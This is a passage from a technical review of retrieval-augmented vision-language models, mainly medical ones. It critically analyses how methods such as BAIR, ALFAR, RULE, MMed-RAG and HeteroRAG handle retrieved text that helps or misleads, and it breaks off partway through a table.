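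BAIR raised accuracy in all six cases, but for DeepSeek-VL and the two satellite models the gain was smaller than one standard deviation across repeated evaluations. Even with BAIR, both satellite models were less accurate with retrieval than without it.

Jung and Wang attribute BAIR's gains to more corrections as well as less degradation. But when they applied BAIR to plain retrieval, the correction rate fell in five of the six cases. BAIR reduced interference failures but increased usage failures, especially on the X-rays. In the sixth case, with Qwen2.5-VL (listed at 7 billion parameters in one table and 3 billion in others), the correction rate nearly doubled. The retrieved text in that test never contains the answer, so the improvement came from better use of the image.

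Separate tests of BAIR's two components on MedGemma-4B also suggest that the two failures have partly separate causes. Restoring attention to the image prevented more of the damage but corrected fewer errors, while penalizing the ends of the text kept the correction rate fairly high but left much of the damage. A remedy for one failure may therefore do little for the other.

BAIR added only about 10% to the running time on X-rays and 5% on photos of people. Instructing the model to rely on the image over the text adds even less time, but it lowered MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 66.3% to 65.4%.

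### Stored knowledge against retrieved knowledge

An, Nie and colleagues (2025) give almost the opposite diagnosis in *Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models via Adaptive Logits Fusion*. They argue that models give too much attention to the image and too little to the relevant parts of the retrieved text, and that stored and retrieved knowledge favor different answers. Their method, ALFAR, needs no training and shifts attention from the image to retrieved passages according to their relevance to the question. It also separates the contributions of stored and retrieved knowledge to the model's output scores (logits), then weights and combines them.

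The choice of weights can change the answer. Suppose a model scores "no" two points above "yes" without retrieval, and "yes" one point above "no" with retrieval. Adding the two sets of scores with equal weight gives "no", while giving the scores with retrieval three times the weight gives "yes". The triple weighting produces an interference failure if the retrieved text is misleading, and the equal weighting produces a usage failure if the text is correct.

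An and colleagues report that ALFAR beats earlier methods by large margins across several models and benchmarks. *When RAG Hurts* retested it on four models and three datasets, and found that it did better than plain retrieval in only five of twelve comparisons, worse in six and the same in one. The largest gain was 2.4 points and the largest loss was 5.3. The retest comes from the developers of a rival method, and it used passages selected for their relevance, so ALFAR's relevance weighting had less room to help. Still, it's hard to argue that models in general attend too little to retrieved text if shifting attention towards it hurts about as often as it helps.

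A later method, KCM, identifies and removes neurons that encode coarse stored knowledge, then boosts the retrieved text's contribution to the output scores. An, Nie and colleagues (2026) again report large gains in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation*. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show whether removing the neurons helps by itself, which would mean that stored knowledge was blocking the use of the text. Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CC VQA*, also blame conflicts between stored knowledge and retrieved text, and observe that models may ignore the text or combine it inconsistently with their stored knowledge.

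Jia, Du and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, test whether a model keeps its own answer or follows supplied information that contradicts it. Their benchmark, MMKC-Bench, has 1,593 items about well-known people, buildings, brands, gestures and similar subjects. They first record the model's answer to a question. They then ask again after adding a second image of the same subject with a false description, such as one that calls the Sydney Opera House the Eiffel Tower or gives the wrong birth year for Elon Musk.

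On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its own answer 67% of the time and switched to the false one 30% of the time, compared with 65% and 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates varied widely by kind of fact. Qwen2.5-VL-7B adopted a false date about a person 96% of the time but a false occupation only 5% of the time. It was also misled less often about what an image showed (15%) than about facts concerning its subject (48%). One likely reason is that the model can check a building's name against the picture, but a photo of Musk doesn't show his birth year.

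Jia and colleagues conclude that multimodal models favor their own knowledge and need to get better at using external evidence. Their test doesn't support the second conclusion, because the evidence was false and a model that rejected it was often right to do so. To test whether models fail to use evidence, researchers would need to give them correct evidence on questions they had previously answered wrong.

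The benchmark also tests whether models can recognize that a conflict exists. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognized 87% of the conflicts over an entity's identity but only 51% of those over facts about it. Its weakness on facts may therefore come partly from failing to notice the contradiction, which it must do before it can decide which source to trust.

### Long prompts and misplaced evidence

Retrieval systems usually return several passages, and the model may overlook the useful one. *When RAG Hurts* varies the number of passages given to LLaVA-1.5-7B on InfoSeek, a set of questions that require detailed knowledge about what a photo shows. Without retrieval, the model answers 8.01% of the questions correctly.

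| Number of passages | Selected for relevance | Ordinary image search | Ordinary search with MAD-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.31% | 24.21% | 27.32% |
| 3 | 44.01% | 15.68% | 22.81% |
| 5 | 40.46% | 9.86% | 21.20% |

With ordinary search, going from one passage to five removed almost all the benefit of retrieval. Length alone can't explain this, because going from one to five lowered the model's score by less than three points when the passages were selected for relevance. Most of the loss probably came from irrelevant text. MAD-RAG prevented much of the loss without removing any passages, so the useful passage was often in the prompt and the model had failed to use it.

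The position of evidence in the retrieved text also matters. Jung and Wang found that the wording of generated X-ray reports overlapped most with the end of the retrieved text, and that accuracy was highest when the necessary evidence appeared only in the final fifth. They infer that many answers are correct only because the model copies from the end and the answer happens to be there. But this comparison uses different questions for each position, and radiology reports often end with a summary of the main findings, which is what the model had to produce. Moving the same evidence to different positions in the prompt would be a cleaner test.

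Shortening the retrieved text also helped in some cases. LongLLMLingua, a tool that drops less informative words from a prompt, raised SkySenseGPT's accuracy on satellite images from 65.7% to 70.0% and EarthDial's from 91.3% to 94.4%. Both models were then more accurate than they had been without retrieval, which BAIR alone had not achieved, so distracting text seems to have been the larger problem for them. But shortening lowered DeepSeek-VL's accuracy on photos of people by about three points.

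### The same evidence as text or as an image

A retrieved document can enter the prompt as plain text or as a picture of the page. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested whether the format changes how readily 13 models follow the document. To establish a model's own answer to a question, they asked the question five times and kept it only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of the same text, and counted the model as following the passage only if three responses in a row gave the passage's answer.

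If $F_I$ and $F_T$ are the rates at which a model follows the image and the text, their measure is

$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T}$$

A positive value means the model follows the passage more often when it is an image than when it is text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.86 on one dataset, ConflictQA, which means it followed image passages 2.5 times as often as text passages. On the other dataset, NQ-Swap, an older LLaVA model scored −34.17, which means it followed image passages about half as often as text passages. Most of the open models scored much closer to zero.

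The preferences became larger and less stable when the prompt contained a text and an image that supported different wrong answers. On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored −68.98 when the text came last and 73.82 when the image did. Eight of the 13 models reversed their preference on that dataset when the order changed, and seven of those eight favored whichever came last. Some of the apparent bias towards text or images may therefore be a bias towards the evidence that comes last in the prompt.

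To look for a cause, Lee and colleagues kept the weights of Qwen2.5-VL fixed but prepared its images as LLaVA does, in views of 336 by 336 pixels. With a single piece of evidence, its score on NQ-Swap fell from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's own −34.92. Giving LLaVA images resized as Qwen does changed its score by only four points. The drop in Qwen2.5-VL's score is causal evidence that image preparation affects which source it follows. The reason may simply be that small views can make a page of text harder to read.

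The format of a passage can also affect how well a model uses correct evidence. For 170 questions, Lee and colleagues placed the passage containing the answer among nine irrelevant text passages. When the correct passage was in the middle, showing it as an image improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers by 6.59 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. The image may have helped because it stood out among nine blocks of text. These experiments use pictures of text, so they don't show how a model would weigh a written report against an X-ray.

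Lee and colleagues also tried DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training it to prefer the factual answer over one supported by a misleading image. When the image came last, the image preference fell slightly, from 68.47 to 65.57. But when the text came last, the text preference grew from −68.89 to −88.08. The training pairs covered only errors caused by images, which may be why the model learned to favor text rather than to judge the evidence. SFT reduced the imbalance in both orders, though only from −68.97 to −67.07 when the text came last. SFT also used an additional dataset, so comparing it with DPO does not isolate the effect of the loss.

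### How much the untrained model can already do

If a correction fixes an answer without changing the weights, the model must already have been able to produce that answer. This is unsurprising for interference failures, because the model had answered those questions correctly without retrieval. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, MAD-RAG restored 74.68% of the answers that retrieval had spoiled on OK-VQA, 70.18% on Encyclopedic VQA and 44.44% on InfoSeek. In Jung and Wang's tests of SkySenseGPT on satellite images, MAD-RAG restored only 23.46% of such answers and BAIR restored 24.81%.

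Questions that a model misses both with and without retrieval are a better test of hidden ability. MAD-RAG answered up to 24.46% of them correctly, depending on the dataset, and BAIR answered 15.05% with SkySenseGPT and 7.62% with EarthDial. In these cases, the models could use the evidence but normally didn't. The figures are lower bounds, since a better correction might recover more. But for most of these questions, nobody has yet shown that the models have the ability, and they may need further training to gain it.

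This makes preference tuning look more promising against interference than against usage failures. To prevent interference, training may only need to change how the model weighs sources it can already interpret, which seems feasible with LoRA's small parameter changes. Training would still have to teach the model when to rely on the text. BAIR can't do this because it restores attention to the image whether the retrieved text is right or wrong. The best correction strength also varies between tasks.

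## Preference pairs from answers given with and without retrieval

RULE and MMed-RAG both use a model's own mistakes to teach it when to rely on retrieved text. Both have the model answer each training question with and without retrieved reports, then automatically compare the two answers with the correct one. RULE trains on questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. MMed-RAG adds questions that the model answers correctly only with retrieval, and questions that it answers correctly even when given the wrong image.

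### How RULE builds its pairs

Xia and colleagues split each dataset's training reports into two parts. They train the retriever on one part, and GPT-4 turns the other into yes/no questions for preference tuning. Each question then goes through four steps:

1. The retriever finds reports that match the image.
2. The model answers from the image and the question alone.
3. The model answers again with the reports in its prompt.
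4. If the first answer was right and the second was wrong, the program keeps the question. The true answer becomes the preferred answer, and the wrong answer becomes the dispreferred one.

The program discards every other question, including those that the model gets wrong both times. The table shows how many questions remained.

| Dataset | Questions tried | Questions kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
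| IU-Xray | 6,761 | 1,579 | 23.4% |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 6,271 | 2,259 | 36.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 4,951 | 1,106 | 22.3% |

Retrieval seems to have made more correct answers wrong here than in testing. The published accuracies and over-reliance ratios imply that this happened on about 11% of the test questions in IU-Xray, 16% in Harvard-FairVLMed and 19% in MIMIC-CXR. The paper does not explain the gap, which may have arisen because the model received a different number of reports in the two settings.

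The model then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. The published algorithm stores the image and the two answers but does not list the reports in the prompt. The reports presumably belong there, because the model already answered correctly without them and would learn nothing about retrieval from a pair that left them out.

### Choosing how many reports to retrieve

RULE also chooses k, the number of reports to place in the prompt, without training the answering model. Too few reports may omit the relevant fact, and too many may add misleading text.

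For each candidate k, Xia and colleagues measure the model's error rate on n validation questions. They then test whether the true error rate could plausibly exceed a chosen limit, α. If the measured rate a is below α, one bound on the p-value is

$$p = \exp\!\left(-n\left[a\log\frac{a}{\alpha} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-\alpha}\right]\right)$$

They compute another bound from the binomial distribution and use the smaller of the two. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates, where δ is the accepted risk of passing a bad one.

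Suppose there are 1,000 validation questions, five candidates, an error limit of 25% and a δ of 10%, so the p-value threshold is 0.02. A candidate with a 20% error rate passes because its p-value is below 0.001. One with a 24% error rate has a p-value of about 0.66, so it fails even though its measured rate is below the limit. The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same distribution as the validation questions.

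### What tuning added

RULE's ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method, gives the accuracy of LLaVA-Med-1.5 in five settings.

| Setting | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.47% | 63.03% | 75.79% |
| Plain retrieval | 77.15% | 66.21% | 67.35% |
| Retrieval with calibrated k | 78.62% | 80.61% | 76.54% |
| Plain retrieval and preference tuning | 84.07% | 84.81% | 80.14% |
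| Calibrated k and preference tuning | 87.84% | 87.12% | 83.92% |

Preference tuning added 6.9 points over plain retrieval on IU-Xray, 18.6 on Harvard-FairVLMed and 12.8 on MIMIC-CXR. On MIMIC-CXR, retrieval made the model worse before preference tuning and better after it.

However, calibrating k alone added 14.4 points on Harvard-FairVLMed, so much of the damage there was avoidable without preference tuning. With k already calibrated, tuning added 9.2, 6.5 and 7.4 points on the three datasets. These gains better estimate what tuning contributes to a carefully configured retrieval system.

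Xia and colleagues also report that, averaged over the three datasets, the error rate fell by 42.9% and the over-reliance ratio by 47.3% in relative terms. The over-reliance ratio averaged 51% before tuning, so this reduction would leave it at about 27%.

From these two figures, we can roughly estimate that of every 100 errors before tuning, about 51 were interference failures, in which retrieval spoiled the answer, and 49 were other errors. After tuning, about 57 errors remained, including 15 interference failures. Tuning therefore removed about 70% of the interference failures but only about 15% of the other errors, as one would expect from pairs built entirely from interference failures.

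### Questions or captions

RULE's preference pairs can also come from captioning, where the model describes an image instead of answering a question about it. Xia and colleagues trained three models, one on question pairs, one on caption pairs and one on a mixture of both, and tested them all on yes/no questions.

| Training pairs | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 81.61% | 67.49% | 77.42% |
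| Questions | 84.07% | 84.81% | 80.14% |
| Both | 76.33% | 67.96% | 78.99% |

Question pairs did best on all three datasets. Xia and colleagues suggest that caption pairs only push the model's answers away from the retrieved text, while question pairs teach the model to balance that text against its own knowledge.

A simpler explanation is that the question pairs had the same format as the test. The advantage was only 2.5 points on IU-Xray and 2.7 on MIMIC-CXR, but 17.3 on Harvard-FairVLMed, where the balance of "yes" and "no" answers probably also contributed. Neither explanation shows why the mixture did worse than captions alone on IU-Xray.

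### The risk of one-sided pairs

RULE builds every preference pair from a question that the model answered correctly without the retrieved reports and incorrectly with them. A model could satisfy all of these pairs by learning to ignore retrieved text, and the training data would not penalize this because RULE discards the questions where retrieval helped.

The over-reliance ratio would not reveal the problem either. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model had an accuracy of 71.5% with retrieval and a ratio of 36.8%. If it learned to ignore the retrieved text, its ratio would fall to zero, the best possible score, but its accuracy would fall to 70% because it would lose all 120 repairs.

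RULE's tuned model probably did not ignore the retrieved reports entirely, because its accuracy still depended on how many it was given. Calibrating that number, k, after tuning changed accuracy by 3.8 points on IU-Xray, 2.3 on Harvard-FairVLMed and 3.8 on MIMIC-CXR. Before tuning, calibration had raised accuracy by 14.4 and 9.2 points on the last two datasets, so the model had apparently become much less sensitive to what it retrieved.

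RULE's attention maps are also ambiguous. In one randomly chosen case, the tuned model paid less attention to the retrieved reports and more to the question. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning reduced the model's over-reliance on the reports, but a model learning to ignore all reports would show the same change.

RULE omits two further measurements that would help settle the matter. The first is the tuned model's accuracy without retrieval, which would show how much the model still gains from the retrieved reports. The second is KUD, the share of the model's original errors that remain when it has those reports.

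Studies of text-only models have addressed similar risks by varying the training data. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) compared a model trained on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant search results with one trained only on top-ranked results. The model trained on the mixture scored 0.2 points higher when the test prompt contained a top-ranked result and 3.2 points higher when it contained a random result. Training only on top-ranked results had the opposite bias from RULE's training because it made the model too likely to use irrelevant text.

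Tests can also cover both correct and misleading context. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a condition in which the supplied context is correct, which makes blanket distrust "detectable rather than rewarded". *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) uses separate question sets for correct retrieved text and for text that contradicts the right answer. A similar test of RULE would measure its accuracy separately on correct and misleading reports.

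### MMed-RAG's three kinds of pair

Xia and colleagues designed MMed-RAG partly to fill this gap. On a conference poster, they use copying homework as an analogy for the three lessons they want to teach the model. A student should think instead of copying blindly, learn how to copy when the problem is too hard, and avoid copying wrong answers.

MMed-RAG also uses a classifier to identify the image as radiology, ophthalmology or pathology, with 99.83% accuracy, and sends it to a retriever trained for that field. The system then cuts off the list of reports where the similarity scores drop sharply. It stops after report i when $\log(S_i/S_{i+1})$ exceeds a threshold, where $S_i$ is the score of the i-th report. For example, with scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.52 and a threshold of 0.2, it would keep the first two reports, because the log ratios are 0.03 and 0.41.

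The three kinds of pair can be called interference pairs, rescue pairs and image pairs.

| Pair | When the program creates it | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | The model is right without the reports and wrong with them | The true answer | The model's answer with the reports |
| Rescue | The model is wrong without the reports and right with them | The true answer | The model's answer without the reports |
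| Image | With the reports, the model gives the true answer from both the real image and an irrelevant, noised one | The true answer, given the real image | The same answer, given the noised image |

Interference pairs follow the same rule as RULE's pairs. Rescue pairs, which RULE lacks, discourage the model from ignoring the reports, because a model that ignored them would tend to give the dispreferred answer.

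The two sides of an image pair differ only in the image. Training makes the true answer more probable given the real image and less probable given the noised one. Ordinary DPO instead compares two answers to the same prompt. Training on image pairs is meant to make the model depend more on the image, and Xia and colleagues offer a proof that it does so under certain assumptions.

To make the noised image, the program takes the image that the retriever rates as least similar to the original, x′, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

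$$x^{*} = \sqrt{\xi}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\xi}\,\varepsilon$$

With ξ at 0.01, the weights would be 0.1 for the image and 0.995 for the noise. Xia and colleagues describe the resulting images as almost entirely random noise.

The paper gives inconsistent rules for choosing image pairs. Its main text also requires the model to answer wrongly when it sees the noised image without the reports, but the algorithm omits this condition. The omission matters for yes/no questions because a model that tends to say "no" whatever the image shows would often meet the algorithm's requirements without copying anything from a report. The extra condition excludes such cases because it requires the reports to have changed the answer.

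### One question under all three rules

Suppose the question is "Is there any pulmonary nodule?" and the X-ray shows none, so the true answer is "no". The model's answers in four settings determine whether the question produces a preference pair.

| Real X-ray alone | Real X-ray with reports | Noised image alone | Noised image with reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Either | Either | Interference pair |
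| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Rescue pair |
| No | No | Yes | No | Image pair |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Rescue pair and image pair |
| No | No | No | No | Image pair under the algorithm, none under the main text |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Either | No pair |

In the first row, the retriever may have returned a report on a similar chest that did have a nodule. Training teaches the model to prefer "no" even when that report is in the prompt. In the second row, the report may describe clear lungs, and training reinforces the model's switch from "yes" to "no".

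In the third row, the model answers "no" from the report even though the image is mostly noise. Training makes that "no" less probable. Because the question allows only two answers, this makes "yes" more probable, although the noised image doesn't support "yes" any better. The pair discourages copying from the report, but it doesn't teach the model to recognize that it can't answer.

The last row shows a usage failure. MMed-RAG builds no pair from such questions, even when the reports contain the necessary evidence. Its rescue pairs come from cases where the model already used the evidence successfully. Training would therefore reduce usage failures only if the model generalized from its successes.

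*RPO* (2025), a text-only method, also builds pairs from questions that the model answers correctly only with retrieval and questions that it answers correctly only without it. It keeps a question of the first kind only if the retrieved text contains the true answer, which makes it more likely that the model got the answer from the text. MMed-RAG has no such check, and one would be hard to add for yes/no questions because a report can contain the word "no" without answering the question. In some of MMed-RAG's pairs, the answer given with retrieval may therefore be correct by chance.

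### How many pairs of each kind

For question answering, Xia and colleagues used about 10,000 pairs in total.

| Field | Image pairs | Rescue pairs | Interference pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology | 1,082 | 1,030 | 1,135 | 3,247 |
| Radiology | 1,612 | 1,989 | 1,235 | 4,836 |
| Pathology | 663 | 523 | 804 | 1,990 |

Ophthalmology has roughly equal numbers of rescue and interference pairs. Radiology has about 60% more rescue pairs than interference pairs, and pathology has about 50% more interference pairs than rescue pairs. If the proportions affect what a model learns, training on the radiology pairs should lead it to use reports more than training on the pathology pairs would, but the paper does not test this.

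In all three fields, the number of image pairs is one third of the total, rounded to the nearest whole number. This is unlikely to be chance, so the researchers probably fixed the number of image pairs instead of using every question that qualified.

Report writing supplied far fewer pairs, with 427 in ophthalmology and 701 in radiology. Interference pairs were the most common in both fields, and rescue pairs were the least common.

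### MMed-RAG's results

The table compares the accuracy of untuned LLaVA-Med-1.5 without retrieval with the same model's accuracy under RULE and MMed-RAG. Quilt-1M and PMC-OA contain pathology images.

| Dataset | Untuned, no retrieval | RULE | MMed-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 75.47% | 87.84% | 89.54% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 75.79% | 83.92% | 83.57% |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 63.03% | 87.12% | 87.94% |
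| Quilt-1M | 62.80% | 68.97% | 72.95% |
| PMC-OA | 59.28% | 61.41% | 64.54% |

MMed-RAG improved on the untuned model everywhere, but it differed little from RULE on the three datasets for which RULE was designed. It scored 1.7 points higher than RULE on IU-Xray and 0.8 higher on Harvard-FairVLMed, but 0.4 lower on MIMIC-CXR. A single accuracy of 88% on Harvard-FairVLMed's 4,285 test questions has a 95% margin of error of about one point. The margin is probably wider in practice, because the questions cover only 713 images and answers about the same image are likely to be related.

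The advantage was larger in pathology, at 4.0 and 3.1 points. MMed-RAG also changed the retriever and how it chose reports, so these gains don't show that the additional pairs helped.

For report writing, the results depend on the measure. On MIMIC-CXR, MMed-RAG raised BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a generated report shares with the reference, from 12.11 to 23.25. But ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words the two share in order, fell from 13.05 to 12.34. Both scores are based on similar wording, so neither directly measures whether the findings are correct.

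### What the ablation scores measure

Each score that Xia and colleagues report in MMed-RAG's question-answering ablations is the mean of accuracy, F1 and AUROC, though it is easy to mistake for accuracy alone. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that it answers correctly. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher "yes" score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case.

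For the full system on IU-Xray, the ablation score is 85.80, the mean of accuracy (89.54), F1 (80.72) and AUROC (87.13). A one-point gain in this score does not correspond to a fixed number of correct answers.

Averaging the metrics can also change which part of the system seems most important. On IU-Xray, retrieval raised accuracy by 9.4 points, from 75.47% to 84.82%, and the later steps added 4.7 points, bringing the tuned system to 89.54%. In the averaged score, retrieval added 8.1 points and the later steps added 8.7, because F1 and AUROC rose sharply after tuning.

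The next table shows the averaged scores for every combination of pairs. The report-writing scores are means of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, three measures of overlap in wording. The first row, from a separate ablation in the same paper, shows the system with its improved retrieval but no preference tuning.

| Pairs used in training | IU-Xray questions | IU-Xray reports | Harvard-FairVLMed questions | Harvard-FairVLMed reports |
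|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.56 | 17.92 | 75.74 | 17.22 |
| Image | 80.19 | 19.38 | 79.42 | 18.37 |
| Rescue | 80.27 | 20.16 | 79.35 | 18.66 |
| Interference | 81.30 | 19.43 | 80.07 | 18.92 |
| Image and rescue | 82.58 | 22.74 | 82.08 | 18.97 |
| Image and interference | 82.96 | 24.50 | 82.87 | 19.22 |
| Rescue and interference | 83.61 | 25.77 | 83.89 | 19.30 |
| All three | 85.58 | 29.69 | 87.02 | 20.31 |

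The paper's table compares these results with the untuned model without retrieval, which scored 68.99 on the IU-Xray questions. Against that baseline, each kind of pair seems to add more than 11 points. But judging by the score for all three kinds together, the tuned versions appear to have used the improved retrieval too. If so, the fairer baseline is the untuned model with that retrieval, which scored 79.56 on IU-Xray. Each kind alone then adds 0.6 to 1.7 points on IU-Xray and 3.6 to 4.3 on Harvard-FairVLMed.

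In the table from Xia and colleagues, combining rescue and interference pairs did better than combining image and interference pairs in all four columns. This supports training against both usage and interference failures, although the advantage on the Harvard-FairVLMed reports was only 0.08 points. Xia and colleagues instead write that image and interference pairs form the best combination of two, and conclude that image neglect and over-reliance are the most prominent problems.

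Using all three kinds gave the best results throughout. But the combinations may also have contained more training pairs, and the paper does not report whether the total was held constant. An experiment with 1,000 pairs in every condition would show whether the gain comes from variety or from more data.

Training on interference pairs alone and on rescue pairs alone also gives surprisingly similar scores, which differ by only 1.0 point on IU-Xray and 0.7 on Harvard-FairVLMed. Interference pairs should make a model more resistant to reports, while rescue pairs should make it more willing to use them. The two kinds may reduce opposite failures by similar amounts, which KID and KUD would show. Alternatively, both may help mainly because they train the model to give correct answers to this type of question.

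### The fall in copying and over-reliance

On Harvard-FairVLMed, the full system reduced the copy-reference rate from 55.08% to 28.19% and the over-reliance rate from 43.31% to 8.38%.

The second reduction is large however the rate is defined. If the rate is a share of errors, as seems likely, the untuned model had about 146 spoiled answers and 192 other errors per 1,000 questions. The tuned system made about 121 errors per 1,000, of which about 10 (8.38%) were spoiled answers. Its other errors therefore fell from 192 to about 111.

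This suggests that MMed-RAG did more than suppress interference. But other errors may have fallen either because the model used reports better or because it answered more questions correctly without them. The tuned model's accuracy without retrieval would distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not give it.

The copy-reference result has a different limitation, since its test uses noised images much like those in the image pairs the model was tuned on. The model may have learned to ignore reports when an image is obviously noise but still copy from them when given a clear X-ray of the wrong patient. It also still used the reports after tuning, as they changed a wrong answer to the right one in more than a quarter of the noised-image cases.

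### How unbalanced answers affect the results

Because GPT-4 wrote the questions from reports, the proportion of "yes" answers depends on what each dataset's reports mention and how GPT-4 phrased the questions. RULE does not state this proportion, but its published results can be used to work it out. If P is precision and R is recall, the share of questions whose true answer is "yes" is

$$p_{yes} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{1-2R+R/P}$$

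One untuned version of the model had 78.32% accuracy, 91.59% precision and 82.38% recall on Harvard-FairVLMed. These figures imply that the correct answer was "yes" for 86.1% of the questions, and the figures for three other untuned versions imply the same share. On IU-Xray, the figures for most versions imply a share of 26.7%.

A program that always answered "yes" would therefore score about 86% on Harvard-FairVLMed without using the image or the reports. RULE scored 87.12% and MMed-RAG 87.94%. A version of RULE with plain retrieval and preference tuning scored 84.81%, slightly lower than always answering "yes".

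The 18.6-point gain from tuning on that dataset may come largely from the model learning to say "yes" more often. The untuned model said "no" far too often, finding only 61% of the true "yes" cases, and the proportions suggest that most of the preferred answers in its training pairs were "yes". Caption pairs would not teach the model to favor "yes", which may be why they did so much worse on Harvard-FairVLMed.

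MMed-RAG's averaged score is also vulnerable to a model that always answers "yes". Such a model would get an F1 of about 92.5 and an AUROC of 50, and its averaged score would be about 76.2. That is slightly higher than the 75.74 the system scored with retrieval and no preference tuning.

However, the tuned models learned more than a preference for "yes". A uniform shift towards "yes" would leave AUROC unchanged, but AUROC on Harvard-FairVLMed rose from 63.05 for the untuned model to 77.08 with RULE and 80.81 with MMed-RAG. The IU-Xray accuracies are also more convincing, because always answering "no" would score about 73% there, compared with 87.84% for RULE and 89.54% for MMed-RAG.

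### Other explanations for the gains

The decoding method also affects these comparisons. In RULE's tests, greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, raised the untuned model's accuracy on Harvard-FairVLMed from 63.03% to 78.32% without retrieval. The lower figure presumably came from sampling, which sometimes picks a less probable token at random.

Sampling would make tuning look more useful than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct "no" a probability of 0.7. It answers correctly 70% of the time with sampling and every time with greedy decoding. If tuning raises the probability to 0.95, sampled accuracy rises by 25 percentage points, even though "no" was already the most likely answer.

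Random sampling could also have put accidental pairs into the training data. If the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it will be right without the reports and wrong with them 21% of the time, even if the reports have no effect. This proportion can't exceed 25% when the probability of a right answer stays the same. Chance could therefore account for many of the pairs from IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, where RULE kept 23.4% and 22.3% of the questions, but it can't fully explain the 36.0% from Harvard-FairVLMed.

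Both methods also take their training questions, test questions and retrievable reports from the same datasets. A model can learn a dataset's usual findings and wording, which will help it on the test even if it has not learned to judge retrieved text. In an external test on pathology images, MMed-RAG raised accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 10.2 on Quilt-1M and 5.3 on PMC-OA.

In radiology, too, results are weaker on questions that GPT-4 did not write. Chen and colleagues applied both methods to Lingshu-7B, a newer model, and tested it on 272 VQA-RAD questions written by medical professionals. The model tuned with RULE answered one more question correctly than the untuned model did without retrieval, and the model tuned with MMed-RAG answered eight more.

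The most important comparison missing from RULE and MMed-RAG is supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, with the same reports in the prompts. This would teach the model the answer format, the usual findings and the balance of "yes" and "no" without using any dispreferred answers. If it matched preference tuning, the contrast between good and bad answers would have added nothing. Both papers instead compare their results with decoding methods and other medical models, and MMed-RAG also includes other retrieval systems.

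The omission matters because preference tuning does not reliably beat supervised training in medicine. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested nine versions of DPO on two medical vision-language models and found inconsistent gains over supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues did include a supervised control with retrieved material when they tested HeteroRAG, and preference tuning led to higher accuracy and lower rates of all three failures.

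## Preference pairs for several knowledge sources at once

RULE and MMed-RAG treat all retrieved reports as one block. The model answers with all of them or none, so comparing its answers shows only whether the block as a whole helped. This is too coarse when the prompt also contains documents such as textbook passages or clinical guidelines, because a misleading report can appear alongside a useful passage. For HeteroRAG, Chen and colleagues developed Heterogeneous Knowledge Preference Tuning, which removes the reports, the documents, or both in turn, and builds a preference pair whenever a removal changes whether the answer is correct.

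### What the search supplies

HeteroRAG finds reports by comparing images with text, as RULE and MMed-RAG do, and uses MMed-RAG's rule to decide how many to keep. To find documents, its query writer produces up to four queries for the research articles, Wikipedia, textbooks and guidelines. Each query returns ten passages, and a ranking model keeps the best two. The prompt therefore contains up to eight passages of at most 1,000 characters each, plus one medical term and up to ten of its relations from the graph.

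To train the query writer, Chen and colleagues had Lingshu-32B write six queries per collection for each training question. Lingshu-32B then judged whether the documents each query retrieved supported the correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning trained the query writer to reproduce the successful queries, and DPO then trained it to prefer them to the unsuccessful ones. HeteroRAG therefore uses preference tuning twice, once to improve the search and once to improve the answers. Preparing the query writer's data took about 22 seconds per question, or 60 hours for 10,000 questions processed one at a time.

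### Removing one source at a time

The tuning algorithm starts with a set of questions, each with an image, a correct answer, and the reports and documents retrieved for it. It processes each question as follows:

1. It finds an irrelevant image, the least similar one among the training images from the same field.
2. The model answers with the real image, the reports and the documents. I call this the full prompt below.
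3. If that answer is right, the model answers again with the irrelevant image in place of the real one. If it gives the correct answer for the original image again, the program stores an image pair.
4. The model answers with the reports removed, with the documents removed, and with both removed.
5. If the full prompt gave a right answer and a removal makes it wrong, the program stores a rescue pair. The true answer is preferred to the one given after the removal.
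6. If the full prompt gave a wrong answer and a removal makes it right, the program stores an interference pair. The true answer is preferred to the one given with the full prompt.

Chen and colleagues call the last two kinds "knowledge utilization" and "knowledge robustness" pairs. These extend MMed-RAG's rescue and interference pairs to each source separately. In both kinds, the training prompt contains the real image, the reports and the documents, no matter which source the program removed to find the pair.

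In the earlier example of a chest X-ray with a mass, the true answer to "is there a mass?" is "yes". The report supports "no", and the document could help the model reach "yes". The table gives five hypothetical sets of answers and the pairs each would produce, leaving out image pairs.

| X-ray alone | With the report | With the document | With both | Pairs stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
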